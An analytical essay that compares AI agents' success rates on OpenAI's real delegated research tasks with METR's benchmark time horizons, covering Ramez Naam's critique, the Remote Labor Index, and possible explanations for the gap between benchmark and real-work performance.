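OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers tasks that its researchers hand to coding agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results. In October, agents working without human help finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

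The last two rows of the table show the result of fitting METR's curve to these percentages, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two bands.

| OpenAI's delegated tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished unaided, two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Finished unaided, four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

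The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months. METR's benchmark horizons, which double every 3.6 months, would have grown 3.9-fold in that time. So the agents also improved on real work, but somewhat more slowly than on benchmarks. The 80% horizon hardly moved, but that row is not very reliable because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than those in either band. If the October result for the longer tasks had been 34% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 20 minutes, and if it had been 36%, the horizon would be 13 minutes.

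Agents succeeded on 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The time bands are based on estimates of human effort, and OpenAI cautions that the mix of tasks changed between March and October.

Even so, researchers value the agents highly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October, at list prices, and the heaviest users $23,000. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of the team's staff for three months' access to the best agents. Interviewees still complained about "AI slop" and the agents' research judgment. They credited people with the ideas they discussed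 behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

In September, OpenAI's earlier report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), said the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, agents were finishing about a third of the tasks that take half a day to a day. Both can be true, because an agent can complete some tasks of a given length and still fail at most of them.

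### Naam's critique

Ramez Naam, an author and investor, compared the two kinds of measurement on 21 November, the day after METR's update. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks and the forecasts built on them greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. Naam attributes this to how evaluators select tasks. They need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, so they favor problems that are more clear-cut than those in actual jobs, even within computer science. Naam says METR understands this problem and is working on it.

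The comparison uses 80% horizons. For real work, Naam gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google, which has begun to publish similar data. The OpenAI figure agrees with the rough fit in the table. Naam then estimates the horizon METR would have measured for each model from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. These estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its real-work horizon, and six hours for Google, 41 times its real-work horizon. The forecasting scenario *AI 2027* overshoots by more than 100 times. Naam also gives a ratio of 133 for OpenAI, but it compares a lower estimate of OpenAI's internal horizon with the estimated 26.7-hour horizon of the best model from any company on 1 September. The ratio of 33 is the better one to quote because it compares like with like.

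An addendum to the post takes up three objections. One is that the Epoch index may be the wrong starting point, since it needs converting to be compared with METR's hours. The conversion affects the size of the gap but can't account for all of it. A working week is about 18 times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's October results at 50%, and neither figure uses the index.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam's post uses little Anthropic data because the company hasn't released anything as detailed as OpenAI has, which Naam calls on it to do. The nearest substitute is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably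 explained most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even an unredacted version wouldn't show how often Claude finishes what Anthropic's staff ask of it, because the assessment concerns progress on benchmarks.

The most important objection is that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask for a bug fix when the fault lies in somebody else's system, or for a speed-up that the hardware can't deliver. METR's benchmark mostly contains tasks that at least one person has completed. If 15% of delegated tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If success fell with task length as steeply as in OpenAI's October curve, an agent with an 80% horizon of just over two hours on possible tasks would then appear to have one of about 16 minutes. If 20% were impossible, no agent could reach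 80% at any task length. So a modest share of impossible tasks could account for a factor of eight in Naam's 33. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive to impossible tasks, so it would be a fairer basis for the comparison.

The choice of judge probably explains some of the rest. When METR had maintainers review patches instead of relying on tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about six times shorter.

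### What the mathematics implies for other work

Like Naam, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, which they describe as a "growing chasm" in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this would lead to superintelligence. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed METR's more creative tests and wasn't surprised that the models were weak on them.

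Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, drew the opposite lesson in the same month. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI advanced in mathematics.

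The disagreement depends on whether AI research resembles mathematics. Mathematics had the best checkers of any field and a long list of precisely stated problems, so Kapoor and colleagues would expect the fastest progress there, and a large number of results doesn't count against their view. But models solved many of those problems without a complete formal proof, which suggests a general skill at reasoning and supports Patel's case. Much AI research also comes with a score, such as how fast a training program runs. Choosing which research to do has no such score, and METR's evaluation-design task is the closest anyone has come to measuring that skill. The newest models are borderline on that task, having improved by a full grade or more in a year. This is too little evidence to show that Patel's forecast is right, but it suggests the skill is less stuck than sceptics sometimes imply.

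The gap may also be growing. Between March and October, the implied horizons at OpenAI grew 2.6-fold while METR's benchmark horizons grew 3.9-fold, which agrees with Kapoor and colleagues. But the difference is small enough that a change in the mix of tasks could have caused it.

### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in October 2025, uses human judges instead of automatic scoring or companies' own records. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and input files for each project, and the judges compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

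The best of the six agents in the first round, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. The length of the projects doesn't explain a score that low, since an agent with GPT-5's horizon and a β of 1 should finish about one in six tasks of 11.5 hours. The kind of work probably explains much of the difference. Many of the projects require an agent to look at images, video or three-dimensional models, and METR also found much shorter horizons on work of that kind. The first-round scores are a poor guide to late 2026, because the horizons METR measures have grown several times over since that round. But the design is still good for tracking open-ended work, because the judges see the finished project and can reject it for any reason a client might.

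### Four explanations for the gap

The explanation closest to verifier's law is that agents lack a training signal for these tasks. If this is the main cause, clearer instructions and repeated attempts should help little, and the gap should close quickly wherever somebody builds a usable reward. The small models that Yin and colleagues trained fit this prediction, improving far more at conversation when they were rewarded for it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) adds some evidence from larger models. Progress sped up on three of four measures when reasoning models arrived, and all three were concentrated in programming and mathematics. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. But a program scores those tasks too, so developers could have trained on them and apparently hadn't. OpenAI's results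 by task type also fit this explanation poorly. Agents did badly at writing the code that serves a model, even though a program can test and time that code. They did well at monitoring training runs, which partly involves deciding whether something odd matters.

Unclear instructions would produce a gap even in a model with excellent judgment. People leave a lot unsaid when they delegate to a colleague, who knows last week's decisions and which parts of the code to avoid. METR gives its human testers and agents the same instructions, but OpenAI's time estimates include no such control. If unclear instructions explain the gap, a capable new hire given the same request would also fail often, and an agent would do much better with a full written specification or access to the team's discussions. A company could easily test this by giving recent hires a sample of delegated tasks, word for word,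 and counting how many they finish without asking a question. If they finished about half, the benchmark would not be overstating what agents can do, since METR compares agents with new hires.

Low reliability makes the gap much wider at 80% success than at 50%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents seem to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with any single step. A chain of steps fails if any step does, so agents should fail more often on longer tasks, and a second attempt should often succeed. OpenAI's figures fit this only in part. If a task of four to eight hours were just two shorter ones in a row, agents that finish 46% of the shorter ones would finish 21% of the longer ones, but they finished 35%. Retrying also has limits. GPT-5 failed every attempt at a third of the METR tasks near its time horizon, so even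 with a perfect judge to pick the best of many attempts, its success rate there would have risen only to about two-thirds.

The remaining explanation is that people choose what to delegate, which predicts that success rates will change even when the models don't. For example, if OpenAI's researchers had delegated only serving code in March, the type of task with the lowest success rate (25%), and by October monitoring, the type with the highest, had made up 39% of delegated tasks, the average would have risen to 46% with the same agent. The bias could also go the other way. Researchers who trust agents more may delegate harder tasks, in which case the rise from 23% to 46% would understate the improvement. Testing old and new agents on the same fixed sample of past tasks would settle how much the agents improved.

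People probably also choose which tasks to delegate according to how long the results take to check. If an agent succeeds on 46% of tasks that would take a researcher three hours, and the researcher has to redo every failure from scratch, delegating saves time only if checking each result takes less than 83 minutes. Checking monitoring work or a small experiment often takes only a few minutes. A researcher who would need a whole day to tell whether a proposed research direction is any good has no reason to delegate that question, and OpenAI's percentages don't include it.
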